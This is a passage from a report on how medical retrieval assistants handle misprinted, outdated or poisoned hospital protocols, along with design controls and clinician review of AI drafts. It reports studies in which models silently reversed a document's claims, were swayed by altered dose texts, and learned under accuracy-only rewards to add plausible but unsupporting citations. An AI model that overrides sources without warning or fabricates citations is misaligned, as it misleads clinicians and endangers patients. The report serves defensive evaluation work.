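| New text arguing for the wrong answer | 4.4 | 2.6 | 0.9 |

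The bottom row would score almost perfectly on a faithfulness test. The row above it is closer to the case of a misprinted protocol, because someone changed the claims on pages that were originally correct. Those pages still made most of the answers wrong.

The models resisted misleading documents better on COVID-19 questions. When given a new text arguing for the wrong answer, GPT-5 answered 31.1% of COVID-19 questions correctly, compared with 2.6% of general questions. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained their models harder against COVID-19 misinformation. Developers have probably not given the same attention to the maximum dose of an ordinary drug. Amirshahi and colleagues also found that models can stay accurate if they receive a helpful document along with the bad one, but a hospital library may hold only one page on a drug.

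Models are also particularly likely to be misled by errors in a protocol. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* added false context to medical questions, and accuracy across 11 model configurations fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. The types of false context that misled the models most often were statements presented as authoritative (69.5% of the time) and invented exceptions to a rule (64.1%). Hospital protocols consist largely of authoritative rules and exceptions, so a misprint in one would take a similar form.

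### When documents of different ages disagree

Outdated documents are a more common problem than hostile ones. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) wrote six standard questions, on matters such as dosage and side effects, for each of 1,476 medicines regulated in Australia. They searched for research abstracts published between 1975 and 2025, and five fairly small models answered the questions using five abstracts at a time. The abstracts were either the best matches under a score that also favoured recent work, the ones that contradicted one another most, or the ones that contradicted one another least. The reference answers came from the regulator's leaflets for patients.

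The paper reports that word overlap with the leaflets fell by an average of 18.2% when the models received the most contradictory abstracts instead of the best matches, but its table gives a fall of about 12%. Contradiction may explain only a small part of the drop, since overlap also fell by about 9% with the least contradictory abstracts. Most of the drop probably came from giving the models less relevant text.

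Word overlap is also a poor guide to wrong doses here, as it was in the SmartGuideline trial. The study is more useful as evidence that a system will still find disagreements if it retrieves only recent research. Abstracts from 2010 onwards were more likely to contradict others than abstracts from before 2000.

Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models an old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. The strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the 1,709 changes but carried them over in full only 77.9% of the time. Some of the shortfall was minor, since 91.6% of its answers were clinically correct. The small model Qwen3-4B mixed old and new advice in 4.5% of its answers. Such an answer could pair the new drug with the old dose, a combination neither edition recommends.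 Telling the model to prioritise the revision cut the rate of mixed answers to 2.7%.

Models are much better at spotting an unreliable document from its label than from its content. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues gave 21 models a real guideline excerpt and an altered copy, and asked which was more trustworthy. When the copy had a wrong dose, the models picked the real excerpt 52% of the time, close to chance. When the copy was labelled as an old or archived version, they picked the real one 93% of the time. The models also favoured whichever excerpt came first in 72.7% of all decisions. A search program that ranks an unlabelled old edition first is therefore likely to lead the model to favour it.

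### What the model should do about a suspect document

A developer has four main options besides letting the model silently override the document. Silent overriding is a poor option because it hides the disagreement from the nurse and from whoever could correct the document.

If the model **follows** the document, it gives only the document's figure. This is predictable and easy to test, and it keeps clinical decisions with the people who approved the protocol. However, its safety depends on the accuracy of the library, and with the misprinted page the model gives the nurse the figure of 8 g.

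A model that **follows and flags** gives the document's figure and warns that it differs from another reference. With the misprint, the nurse would read: "The protocol gives a maximum of 8 g a day. The national reference gives 4 g. Check with pharmacy before using this dose." The second figure should come from another document, such as the British National Formulary, rather than from the model's memory, which the nurse can't check.

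A system that flags every difference from the national figure raises false alarms. Suppose a library contains 1,000 doses, of which 50 deliberately differ from that figure and one is a misprint. The system produces 51 warnings, and 50 of them concern correct local rules. Staff who see so many false alarms will soon dismiss the warning about the misprint too.

The model can **refuse** to give the dose and refer the nurse to a pharmacist. This makes sense when the dose is above a ceiling that a pharmacist has set in advance, where repeating the number is more dangerous than giving none. As a general policy, it makes the tool useless. In the Mount Sinai study, a medical model called MediPhi accepted 0% of the false advice, but Dennstädt explains that it had refused to answer almost everything. A refusal may also lead the nurse to look up the dose on the misprinted page.

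The model can ask the user a question before it answers. This works when the user has the missing fact, such as which hospital site or patient group they are asking about. It works badly when the document contains a misprinted limit, because a nurse who asks for the limit doesn't know the correct one.

For doses, the best default is for the tool to follow the source document and flag possible errors. It should refuse doses above a fixed ceiling and ask a question when two current documents cover different patients. Summaries of patient records need a slightly different approach that attributes advice to its source. "The discharge note advises cold milk" leaves the doctor free to disagree, whereas "The patient should drink cold milk" presents someone else's mistake as the tool's own advice.

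### Finding out which rule a system follows

The supplier's description of the rule is not enough, because models often depart from their instructions. A tester can put the same question, "What is the maximum daily dose of Drug A for a 70 kg adult?", to several versions of a test library. This table assumes that the national reference gives 4 g and that the pharmacist's ceiling is 6 g:

| Test library | Follow | Follow and flag | Refuse above the ceiling | Ask |
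|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 g, with a note that the lower limit is deliberate | 3 g | 3 g, no warning needed | 3 g | 3 g |
| 3 g, no explanation | 3 g | 3 g and a warning | 3 g | Asks whether the local limit applies |
| 5 g, a smaller misprint | 5 g | 5 g and a warning | 5 g | Asks for confirmation |
| 8 g, the misprint | 8 g | 8 g and a warning | No dose, contact pharmacy | Asks for confirmation |
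| Two undated editions, 3 g and 4 g | Either figure | Both figures and a warning | Either figure | Asks which edition applies |

An answer of 4 g to any of the first four libraries means that the model has overridden the document.

The tester should record the figure and the warning separately, because a model's output can include a warning about a conflict and still give the memorised answer. A warning that appears only in hidden reasoning does not count, because the nurse cannot see it.

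One drug is too few to support a general conclusion. The test set should include figures misprinted too high and too low, as well as wrong units and wrong patient groups. Some pages should contain a clue to the error, such as a daily maximum that doesn't fit the single dose, and others should be consistent throughout. The set should also include correct local rules in realistic numbers. The test then gives two rates, the share of wrong pages that produced a warning and the share of correct pages that did.

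### Document control

Catching the incorrect 8 g figure before it enters the library takes less work than hoping for a warning each time a nurse asks. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) similarly argues that when guidelines conflict with one another, fixing the search is not enough and somebody has to govern the guidelines themselves.

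Every document needs a named owner, such as the pharmacist responsible for the protocol, who approves changes and receives error reports. The owner should also enter each critical dose in a separate field, along with the reason for any deliberate difference from national guidance. Software can then compare the field with the text and stop the upload if they differ, for example if the field has 3 g and the page has 8 g. If both have 3 g, the assistant can leave out its warning, which removes most of the false alarms in the example above.

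Each edition also needs a version number, an approval date and a next review date. The software should attach the version and status to every passage, because a RAG system may retrieve a passage without the title page. The results from Gorenshtein and colleagues suggest that models use such labels well, at least when asked to choose between two texts. A protocol past its review date may still be correct, so a warning is usually a better response than a refusal.

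When a new edition arrives, the hospital has to remove the old one from every place the assistant can search, including the index, stored answers and duplicate files under other names. It should keep an archived copy where the assistant can't search it and log which edition each answer was based on. If someone finds the misprint three weeks later, staff can trace who received the 8 g figure.

Comparing the two editions also produces the questions for a withdrawal test. Bergamaschi and colleagues had a model check candidate differences between editions of BMJ Best Practice. It kept a difference only if it would lead a clinician to a different concrete decision, such as another drug, dose or test, and if the same advice did not appear elsewhere in the other edition. A hospital can apply the same two conditions and ask the assistant about every change that remains. If the assistant still gives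 last year's figure of 4 g, the hospital can check the retrieval log to see whether the old edition is still in the index or the figure came from the model's memory.

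## Design changes that keep answers closer to the source

The assistant can answer 4 g even if the library contains only the correct 3 g protocol. A developer can change the text that goes into the model, how the model produces its answer, or what happens to the answer before the nurse sees it. Medical evidence on these controls is limited. Only five of the 21 sources in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* were empirical studies, and researchers have tested several promising controls only on general questions and small open models.

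### Preparing the text

Models follow a short excerpt better than a full monograph, as the Google study found, but each dose has to stay with its conditions when the text is cut. A program that cuts the text every 200 words might separate "maximum 3 g a day" from the limit for patients under 50 kg. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* describes an assistant whose developers split every drug monograph into four sections, one of which holds the doses together with their adjustments.

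A developer can also turn each table row into a complete sentence, such as "The maximum daily dose of Drug A for patients under 50 kg is 2 g", so that it still makes sense if the search retrieves it alone. This makes the text longer, and a pharmacist has to check the conversion.

The search can also favour passages about the right drug. *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury* (Rao, Cholankeril and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides 1,343 drug monographs into 8,759 segments. Its search gives priority to the drug in the question and weights some sections of a monograph more than others. This should reduce misattribution, but strict filtering can remove text needed for the answer. In the NICE system described in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, sending the model five passages instead of ten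 slightly lowered the share of the needed material it received. If the lost passage is the one about patients with low body weight, a later check against the retrieved passages can't detect the omission.

### Stricter instructions

Improving the prompt takes little work and can keep answers much closer to the source. In *Protocol-constrained AI enhances tacrolimus dosing accuracy in kidney transplant care*, Bizer, Garcia Valencia and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 the Mayo Clinic's protocol for tacrolimus, a drug that prevents rejection of a transplanted kidney. Each of the 288 simulated cases consisted of a blood level, the current daily dose and a target range. With the first prompt, 72.9% of the answers followed the protocol and 13.9% contained a potentially harmful error, such as raising a dose that should have gone down. The team then told the model to verify the current dose, the cut-offs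 and the percentages in a fixed order. Adherence rose to 91.7%, and potentially harmful errors fell to 1.0%, or three cases.

The team wrote the second prompt after reviewing the errors on these cases, so it would probably do worse on new ones. The three remaining harmful errors all occurred near a threshold. In two of them, the model reduced the dose when the protocol required staff to withhold it. Ordinary software can exactly apply a protocol with three numerical inputs and fixed rules, so such a protocol doesn't need a language model.

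Instructions had a smaller effect on freely written summaries. Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026), in *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, had three models write 4,500 summaries of simulated menstrual-health records. Telling the models to stay within the record lowered the share of unsupported claims from 24.2% to 18.8%, according to an automatic classifier that nobody had validated against expert judgments. The summaries also became harder to read, by about two US grade levels, and the smallest model left out slightly more information.

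A prompt may also have to work against the model's training. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise pairs of documents that were identical except for one claim, which the model either believed or disbelieved. Every model trained to be helpful and harmless summarised the disbelieved version less faithfully, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. In the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3, the gap grew from 4.2 to 31.2 points after developers trained it on preferred and rejected answers. After that training, the model reversed the document's claim without warning in 46.9% of summaries on safety-related topics. Asking for faithful summaries did not solve the problem, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made it worse in the larger models.

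These documents contained false or contested claims rather than unusual doses, so the rates don't apply to a hospital protocol. But a protocol that looks unsafe to the model could trigger the same behaviour. A supplier that switches to a newer model therefore has to repeat the conflict cases, even if the new model is better at everything else.

### Decoding that favours the document

Context-aware decoding changes how the software picks each token. It runs the model twice, with and without the document, and rewards the tokens that the document made more likely:

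score = log p(with) + γ × [log p(with) − log p(without)]

Here γ sets the strength of the correction. The invented probabilities from the earlier example change as follows when γ is 1:

| Next token | Without the protocol | With the protocol | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.007 |
| "3" | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.990 |
| "2" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.003 |

The nurse's chance of seeing 4 g falls from one in four to less than one in a hundred. But the method can make a correct answer wrong. Suppose another drug's protocol sets a limit of 4 g, which matches what the model learned in training, and a lower limit of 2 g for light patients. For a 70 kg patient, the model with the protocol gives "4" a probability of 0.68 and "2" a probability of 0.30. If the probabilities without the protocol are the same as in the table, the method raises "2" to 0.62 and lowers "4" to 0.37. The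 protocol made "2" three times as likely, so the method raises its probability further, even though the 2 g limit doesn't apply to this patient.

*Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) tested six open models with up to 14 billion parameters on general questions. Context-aware decoding raised scores by 7.8 points when the passage contradicted the model's memory but lowered them by 2.1 points on ordinary passages. The paper's own method compares the full prompt with two altered versions, one with an unrelated passage and one with an instruction to ignore the passage. It raised scores by 7.2 points on contradicting passages and 0.8 points on ordinary ones, but it requires processing three prompts for every token. When the passage lacked the answer, the method raised the share of "unknown" replies from 44.1% to 50.0%, so the models still answered half of the questions they should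 have declined.

A simpler method corrects only the answers that need it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accept or Repair*, let the same six models answer normally and kept any answer whose words occurred in the passage. If the words were missing, the software tried up to two corrected versions. Scores rose by 12.5 points on contradicting passages and 2.3 on ordinary ones, and the method used 1.71 times the processing. A strict prompt alone raised scores by 2.2 points on contradicting passages and did not raise them on ordinary ones.

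This method would try to correct "4 g", because that figure isn't in the 3 g protocol, but would accept "2 g" for a 70 kg patient. Even with the method, the average score on contradicting passages was only 72.8 out of 100. All of these techniques need detailed access to the model's token probabilities, which commercial services generally don't provide, so they are mainly an option for hospitals and suppliers that run their own models.

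### Training for faithfulness

Training a model to give correct answers can make it less faithful to its sources. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) describes a model with 7 billion parameters that learned to search medical sources and then answer exam-style questions with citations. When training rewarded only correct answers, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims with no citation, or with one that didn't support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. The model had learned to answer from memory and add plausible-looking citations.

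The team then made the reward for accuracy depend on the evidence:

reward = accuracy × gate + smaller terms for faithfulness, relevant searches and brevity

The gate is 1 if the cited evidence supports every claim in the explanation, and 0 otherwise. A correct answer with one unsupported claim therefore earns no credit for accuracy. With the gate, the rate of unsupported claims fell to 4.7%, and accuracy was 75.1%. With the separate faithfulness term but no gate, the rate of unsupported claims was 12.8%.

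Another test by Chen and colleagues gives better evidence that the model had come to rely on its sources. When they replaced the retrieved evidence with irrelevant text, accuracy fell by 17 points in the gated model and by only 5 in the model trained on correct answers alone. But they didn't test altered doses, and a model can cite a supportive passage for a claim it had already learned in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested cases more like the conflict cases. It rewarded answers that the supplied text supported "regardless of whether it seems factually correct", and this improved results on contradicting passages that the model had not trained on.

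Few hospitals can train a model themselves. A buyer can still ask the supplier whether its training rewarded faithfulness or only correct answers.

### Selecting lines instead of writing sentences

If the model never writes the answer's text, it can't change a digit. Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLLM*, tested this idea on three sets of guidelines:

| | University College London Hospital | Somerset NHS Trust | NICE |
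|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 96 | 50 | 500 |
| Average guideline length | 746 words | 3,153 words | 5,224 words |
| Content | Acute care | Mostly cancer complications | National guidance |
| Who wrote the questions | Clinicians | Clinicians | A language model, with expert review |

The model first chose one guideline from an index. The researchers compared four ways of extracting the answer from that guideline. In line selection, the software numbers every line of the guideline, the model replies with line numbers, and the software prints those lines. In direct copying, the model types out the relevant sentences itself. In the "minimal safe" method, the model also types out sentences, but is told to choose the smallest set that answers the question and covers any safety-critical points. In the draft-first method, one model answers from memory, and a second picks guideline sentences that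 support, extend or correct the draft.

The next table shows how the open model GPT-OSS-120B did on the London guidelines. Recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in the output, and precision is the share of the output's words that were in the reference answer.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line selection | 94% | 54% | 109 words |
| Direct copying | 83% | 79% | 45 words |
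| Minimal safe | 80% | 74% | 45 words |
| Draft-first | 87% | 42% | 118 words |

Some of the difference in recall probably comes from how the prompts were worded. The line-selection prompt instructed the model to choose the maximum number of relevant lines and to include a line when unsure, whereas the direct-copying prompt instructed it to prefer the minimum. The study therefore can't separate the benefit of line numbers from the benefit of asking for more text.

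Three clinicians, all authors of the paper, rated the answers from two of the methods against the original London guidelines:

| Completeness | Line selection | Minimal safe |
|---|---|---|
| Just right | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

A developer who asks for the shortest safe answer could therefore lose important content in one answer out of six. Line selection had no major omissions, which is encouraging, but with 96 questions the true rate could still be about 3%. Four of its answers were also irrelevant.

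Line selection did less well on long documents. With full NICE guidelines, answers from the draft-first method contained 95% to 97% of the medical terms in the reference answers, depending on the model, compared with 85% to 94% for line selection. One model's line selections averaged 441 words, too many for a nurse looking up a single dose. When the researchers narrowed each guideline to its most relevant sections first, line selection again had the highest recall.

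The paper presents extraction as an alternative to rewriting, but none of its comparisons includes a system that writes its final answer freely. It therefore doesn't show how many wrong doses line selection would prevent. Printing the original lines guarantees that every word comes from the guideline, while direct copying guarantees this only if software compares the output with the original text.

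A model can still select a dose without its conditions. The London guidelines averaged about ten words per line, so one sentence often ran over several lines, and a model could select "maximum 2 g a day" without the line above it, which says this dose is only for patients with low body weight. Numbering whole rules instead of printed lines would prevent this. Ive and colleagues also left out tables and flowcharts, where many doses appear.

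### Checking numbers and looking up doses

If the model does write the answer, software can compare every number in it with the source before the nurse sees it. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside system that rejects any text containing a number it can't trace to the model's input, and shows a standard fallback message instead. This filter would block "4 g". It takes little computation, but according to the paper it "bounds fabrication but not misinterpretation". It would also block a correct calculation, such as a daily total that the protocol doesn't spell out, unless the software can do the same calculation.

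More ambitious rules compare whole statements. Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, split 104 discharge summaries into 3,786 statements and matched each one with the patient's record. Fixed rules then compared numbers, units, negation and the order of events. The paper reports a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82, but these measure how well the program recognised supported statements. The same results look weaker as a test for errors:

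| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statements | 656 | 288 | 944 |
| Supported statements | 502 | 2,340 | 2,842 |

The program missed 31% of the unsupported statements, and 43% of its warnings were false alarms. The paper reports that removing the number check lowered recall from 0.82 to 0.66, which is hard to explain. A statement had to pass every check to count as supported, so removing one should have allowed more supported statements to pass.

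In a structured dose lookup, the model identifies the drug, the patient group and the kind of dose, but doesn't generate the number. Ordinary software fetches the figure from a database and places it in a fixed sentence. This is attractive because model-generated doses can be unreliable. In *User Beware*, a study of dosing for patients with kidney impairment, agreement with the drug reference Lexicomp ranged from 5.7% for Gemini to 72.3% for OpenEvidence, a medical search tool. When users repeated the same prompt, the recommended daily dose varied by 50% on average for OpenEvidence and by 469% for ChatGPT.

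Evidence for the lookup itself is more limited. *A collaborative large language model for drug analysis* reports that DrugGPT, which draws on clinical drug databases, did better than other language models on several tasks, including dose recommendation. But DrugGPT still writes the answer, so this result supports supplying structured facts to the model rather than bypassing it.

Suitable databases are also hard to find. *DrugRAG* (2025) reports that drug labels from openFDA, the US regulator's public data service, need substantial processing before they can guide treatment. RxNorm, a standard list of drug names, helps match synonyms but contains no clinical recommendations.

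A national database would also return the usual 4 g and appear to confirm the wrong answer. The lookup has to use the hospital's own limit, for example from the separate dose field that the protocol's owner fills in and approves. Setting up these fields takes work, but a hospital can start with the drugs that do the most harm at the wrong dose.

### A second model as checker

A second language model can compare the answer with the protocol and ask the first model to correct any mistakes. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested such a system on European heart guidelines. People then audited all 606 claims that the checker had marked as refuted:

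| Result of the audit | Claims |
|---|---|
| Real hallucination | 284 (47%) |
| Mistake by the checker | 235 (39%) |
| Difference between sources | 50 (8%) |
| Difference between guideline versions | 37 (6%) |

Under a strict test of faithfulness, the last two rows might also count as errors, which would raise the share of justified warnings to 61%. Either way, automatic correction would have targeted 235 claims that the checker flagged by mistake. The paper calls the correction loops "double-edged" because rewriting can introduce new errors. Letting the checker withhold an answer or show a warning is safer than letting it rewrite a dose.

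A checker can also remove correct content without making the rest more reliable. Adding a checking stage to *Swin-Qwen3*, a system that writes radiology reports from images, left the hallucination rate at about 61% and reduced the share of real findings in the reports from 83.4% to 80.4%. This checker had a harder task because the source was an image rather than a written protocol.

The reference an answer is checked against matters as much as the checker. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* cites an earlier system in which mandatory verification by web search cut hallucinations from roughly 10% to 3%, but answers took three to five times as long. If a local protocol differs from the usual 4 g, a web search would probably find the usual figure and lead the checker to reject the correct answer.

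### Withholding the answer

A system can also withhold an answer when its output appears uncertain. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how much they disagree. A simple version would show a dose only if five samples all agree. With the earlier probability of 0.70 for 3 g, this happens 17% of the time, so the nurse would usually get no answer. Like the entropy alarm discussed earlier, the method also misses errors caused by strongly memorized values. If 4 g has a probability of 0.95, then 77% of the time all five samples will be 4 g.

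Taking five samples also requires five times as much processing. Strict safeguards can suppress answers that the documents contain, as in SmartGuideline's prototype. A useful fallback is to show the relevant paragraph of the protocol, with its heading and conditions, so the nurse doesn't have to search for it.

### The 4 g answer and the errors that get through

Suppose the nurse asks for the maximum daily dose of Drug A for a 70 kg patient. The correct answer is 3 g. The model might answer 4 g from memory or copy 2 g from the rule for patients under 50 kg.

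| Control | Effect on "4 g" | Effect on "2 g" |
|---|---|---|
| Short excerpt with its conditions | Removes distracting text, but memory can still prevail | Makes the mistake less likely |
| Strict prompt | Makes the error less likely | Helps only if it makes the model check the weight |
| Context-aware decoding | Usually changes it to 3 g | Can make the error more likely |
| Line selection | Prevents it, because no line contains 4 g | Can still print the wrong rule, though the nurse sees the weight limit if the rule is whole |
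| Check that the number occurs in the protocol | Blocks it | Passes it |
| Lookup in the hospital's dose table | Replaces it with 3 g | Prevents it if the software receives the right weight |
| Second model with the protocol | Should flag it | May flag it if it also receives the weight |
| Withholding when samples disagree | Works if the memory is weak | Works if the model makes the mistake only sometimes |

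Adding a stricter prompt, a faithfulness reward or a number check does little to prevent the 2 g error, because the figure is in the protocol and each of them can accept it. The software also has to check that the dose applies to the patient, by extracting the patient's weight, selecting the rule that covers it and only then reading the dose.

Even a dose lookup fails if the recorded weight is wrong. If someone has entered 48 kg for a patient who weighs 84 kg, the lookup returns 2 g, the second model confirms it, and every sample gives the same answer. A misprinted limit of 8 g in the protocol also passes any control that assumes the protocol is correct. If the assistant correctly answers "3 g a day" but omits the warning about severe liver disease, the answer still passes a number check. Displaying the whole rule and the weight the software used beside the dose would give the nurse a chance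 to notice the wrong weight and the missing warning.

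## How well clinicians catch the errors that remain

Displaying the whole rule beside the dose helps only if the nurse reads it. Many products depend on this kind of check. The model writes a draft, a clinician corrects it, and the signed version goes to the patient or into the record. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, a study of AI-drafted letters to cancer patients, points out that this arrangement relies on reviewers finding every critical error.

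### What reviewers corrected and what they left in

A trial from October 2026 tested that assumption in a children's emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children who were going home to have their discharge documents either put together by staff from standard templates or drafted by an open model on the hospital's own computers and edited by a clinician. The analysis covered 59 conventional and 58 AI-assisted cases. The researchers did not plant errors in the drafts, so any errors the reviewers faced were the model's own.

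Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, according to Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*. Their success depended heavily on the kind of error:

| Error in the draft | Number | Corrected | Left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

Wrong expansions were half of these errors in the drafts and 80% of those that survived review. The counts are small, so even if the errors were independent, the true catch rate could be from 61% to 93% for additions and from 13% to 48% for expansions. Even so, those ranges don't overlap. No discrepancy in the final medical records was seriously consequential, but with only 58 AI-assisted cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. Yesil gives no separate figure for doses.

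An earlier study at NYU Langone Health in New York, *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), gave ten junior doctors two summaries of each of 100 hospital admissions. The patient's own doctors wrote one summary, and a tool based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the other. The junior doctors did not know which was which. They had only ten minutes to read the record and three minutes to edit each summary.

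They changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the doctors' text. Senior doctors then compared the edited versions, again without knowing who had written them. The doctors' version had fewer false statements in 52 of 200 comparisons, the AI version had fewer in 19, and there was no difference in 129. Most differences were slight.

Small and colleagues suggest that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors. The AI drafts may also have contained more errors before editing, since the tool worked from summaries of summaries and often confused the order of events. The study did not count errors in the unedited drafts, so the share that clinicians caught is unknown. The three-minute limit was also tight, since *For the record*, a review of AI scribes, reports that clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a drafted note.

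Studies of AI-drafted replies to patients mostly measure the reviewers' workload. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* reports that 7% of drafts would have been unsafe to send unedited. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of such drafts, reports that clinicians in live pilots seldom used them and nearly always had to edit those they used. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 patient-doctor conversations. None of these figures measures how many bad drafts the clinicians caught.

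### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. A clinician may follow wrong advice, or may miss a problem because the software did not flag it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. It also cites a randomised study in which a language model's wrong answers swayed doctors' diagnoses.

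*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest measurement, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard code for how suspicious the image looks. They also saw a suggested category that they believed came from new AI software. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

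| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced mammogram readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, although they had the image in front of them. Reading a mammogram takes judgement, whereas anyone can compare "4 g" with a protocol, so a nurse should do much better, but only if she opens the protocol.

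Warnings may not stop clinicians from following wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays despite being told the system was unreliable. But relying on software is often sensible. In a simulation with 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while wrong advice reduced accuracy below what they achieved unaided.

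Clinicians do better when finding errors is the whole task. Gertz and colleagues planted errors in 200 radiology reports, including omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of them and less senior doctors 80.0%, according to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*. These figures are limited evidence that human review works, because they come from deliberate proofreading and a spelling mistake is much easier to see than a wrong dose.

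### Why a plausible dose gets through

If a draft discharge note mentions a rash that the child never had, the doctor who examined the child will probably notice, because it conflicts with what the doctor already knows. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice. "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate, and all three are normal in a medical record.

A wrong dose is similar to a wrongly expanded abbreviation. The nurse also remembers 4 g from her training, so her check is not independent of the model's error. Reviewers are probably weakest in the same cases as models, where the source conflicts with what they remember. This is an inference from the abbreviation results, because no experiment in this section reports a separate catch rate for doses.

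Errors are also harder to catch when the text is well written. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which well-structured but fabricated research abstracts persuaded acute care doctors. Omissions are hard to catch because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. They were also common in older systems. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) found them in 47% of GPT-4's summaries.

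### When a product earns trust

The MHRA's report on the second phase of the AI Airlock warns that users may apply less scrutiny as they get used to reliable output, so a check that worked at launch may be weaker a year later. If one draft in 100 contains an error and a doctor signs 20 drafts a day, she will encounter about one error a week, and after several days without one, a quick skim will seem good enough. In the mammography experiment, by contrast, nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, which gave readers far more reason to become suspicious.

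The MHRA based its warning on the judgement of workshop participants, not on a measured decline. It suggests tracking how long clinicians spend on each review and how much they edit. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, which covers a February 2026 discussion of NHS England's summarisation tool, adds falling rates of user feedback as a possible signal. Participants in that discussion attributed overreliance more to the system, the workflow and time pressure than to individuals. They also cautioned that many other things affect how clinicians behave.

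A pilot of an AI scribe shows how hard it is to judge the care doctors take in reviewing notes from how much they edit. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor et al., 2026) reports on 31 doctors who created 7,545 notes with the scribe in the summer of 2024. Of the 960 notes with editing data, 143 (14.9%) had no edits. Individual doctors changed from 1.9% to 69.3% of the words. The doctor who changed 1.9% may have been careless, or may have had clear conversations that the scribe captured well.

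Doctors also assessed 356 of the notes and found significant errors in 19 (5.3%). If unedited notes were as likely as the others to contain a significant error, about 60 of the 7,545 notes (0.8%) would have kept one because they went unedited. This estimate is probably too high, since doctors have less reason to edit a good draft.

Frequent editing doesn't prove careful review either. Clinicians edited 83% of the drafts in the emergency trial and still left most of the wrong expansions in place. Review time and edits are therefore useful mainly as warning signs. If the median review time falls from two minutes to 20 seconds, the hospital should find out why. To measure the catch rate, a hospital has to compare a sample of original drafts with the signed versions and the source documents. It can also plant errors in practice cases, which must stay out of live records.

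### How many errors reach patients

The number of errors that get past review is

errors that get through = drafts × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

In this invented example, a hospital produces 2,000 drafts a week, and each faulty draft contains one major error:

| | Error rate | Errors in drafts per week | Catch rate | Errors that get through per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original product | 1% | 20 | 80% | 4 |
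| Better model, same scrutiny | 0.5% | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| Better model, less scrutiny | 0.5% | 10 | 40% | 6 |

In the last row, the model makes half as many errors as before the upgrade, but more errors reach patients. A supplier that reports only the model's error rate would call this an improvement. Six errors a week add up to about 310 a year, although not all would cause harm.

The catch rate in the formula is an average across kinds of error and should be calculated separately for each. If reviewers catch wrong doses at the 27% rate that the emergency trial found for wrong expansions, a hospital whose drafts contain five wrong doses a week will miss between three and four of them on average, however many odd sentences its staff remove.

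### Links, side-by-side views and highlighting

Interface aids are meant to make checking quicker. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify, which is a good reason to expect these aids to help. But the same review warns that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. A citation could have either effect, depending on whether the nurse reads the cited passage or is simply reassured by the link.

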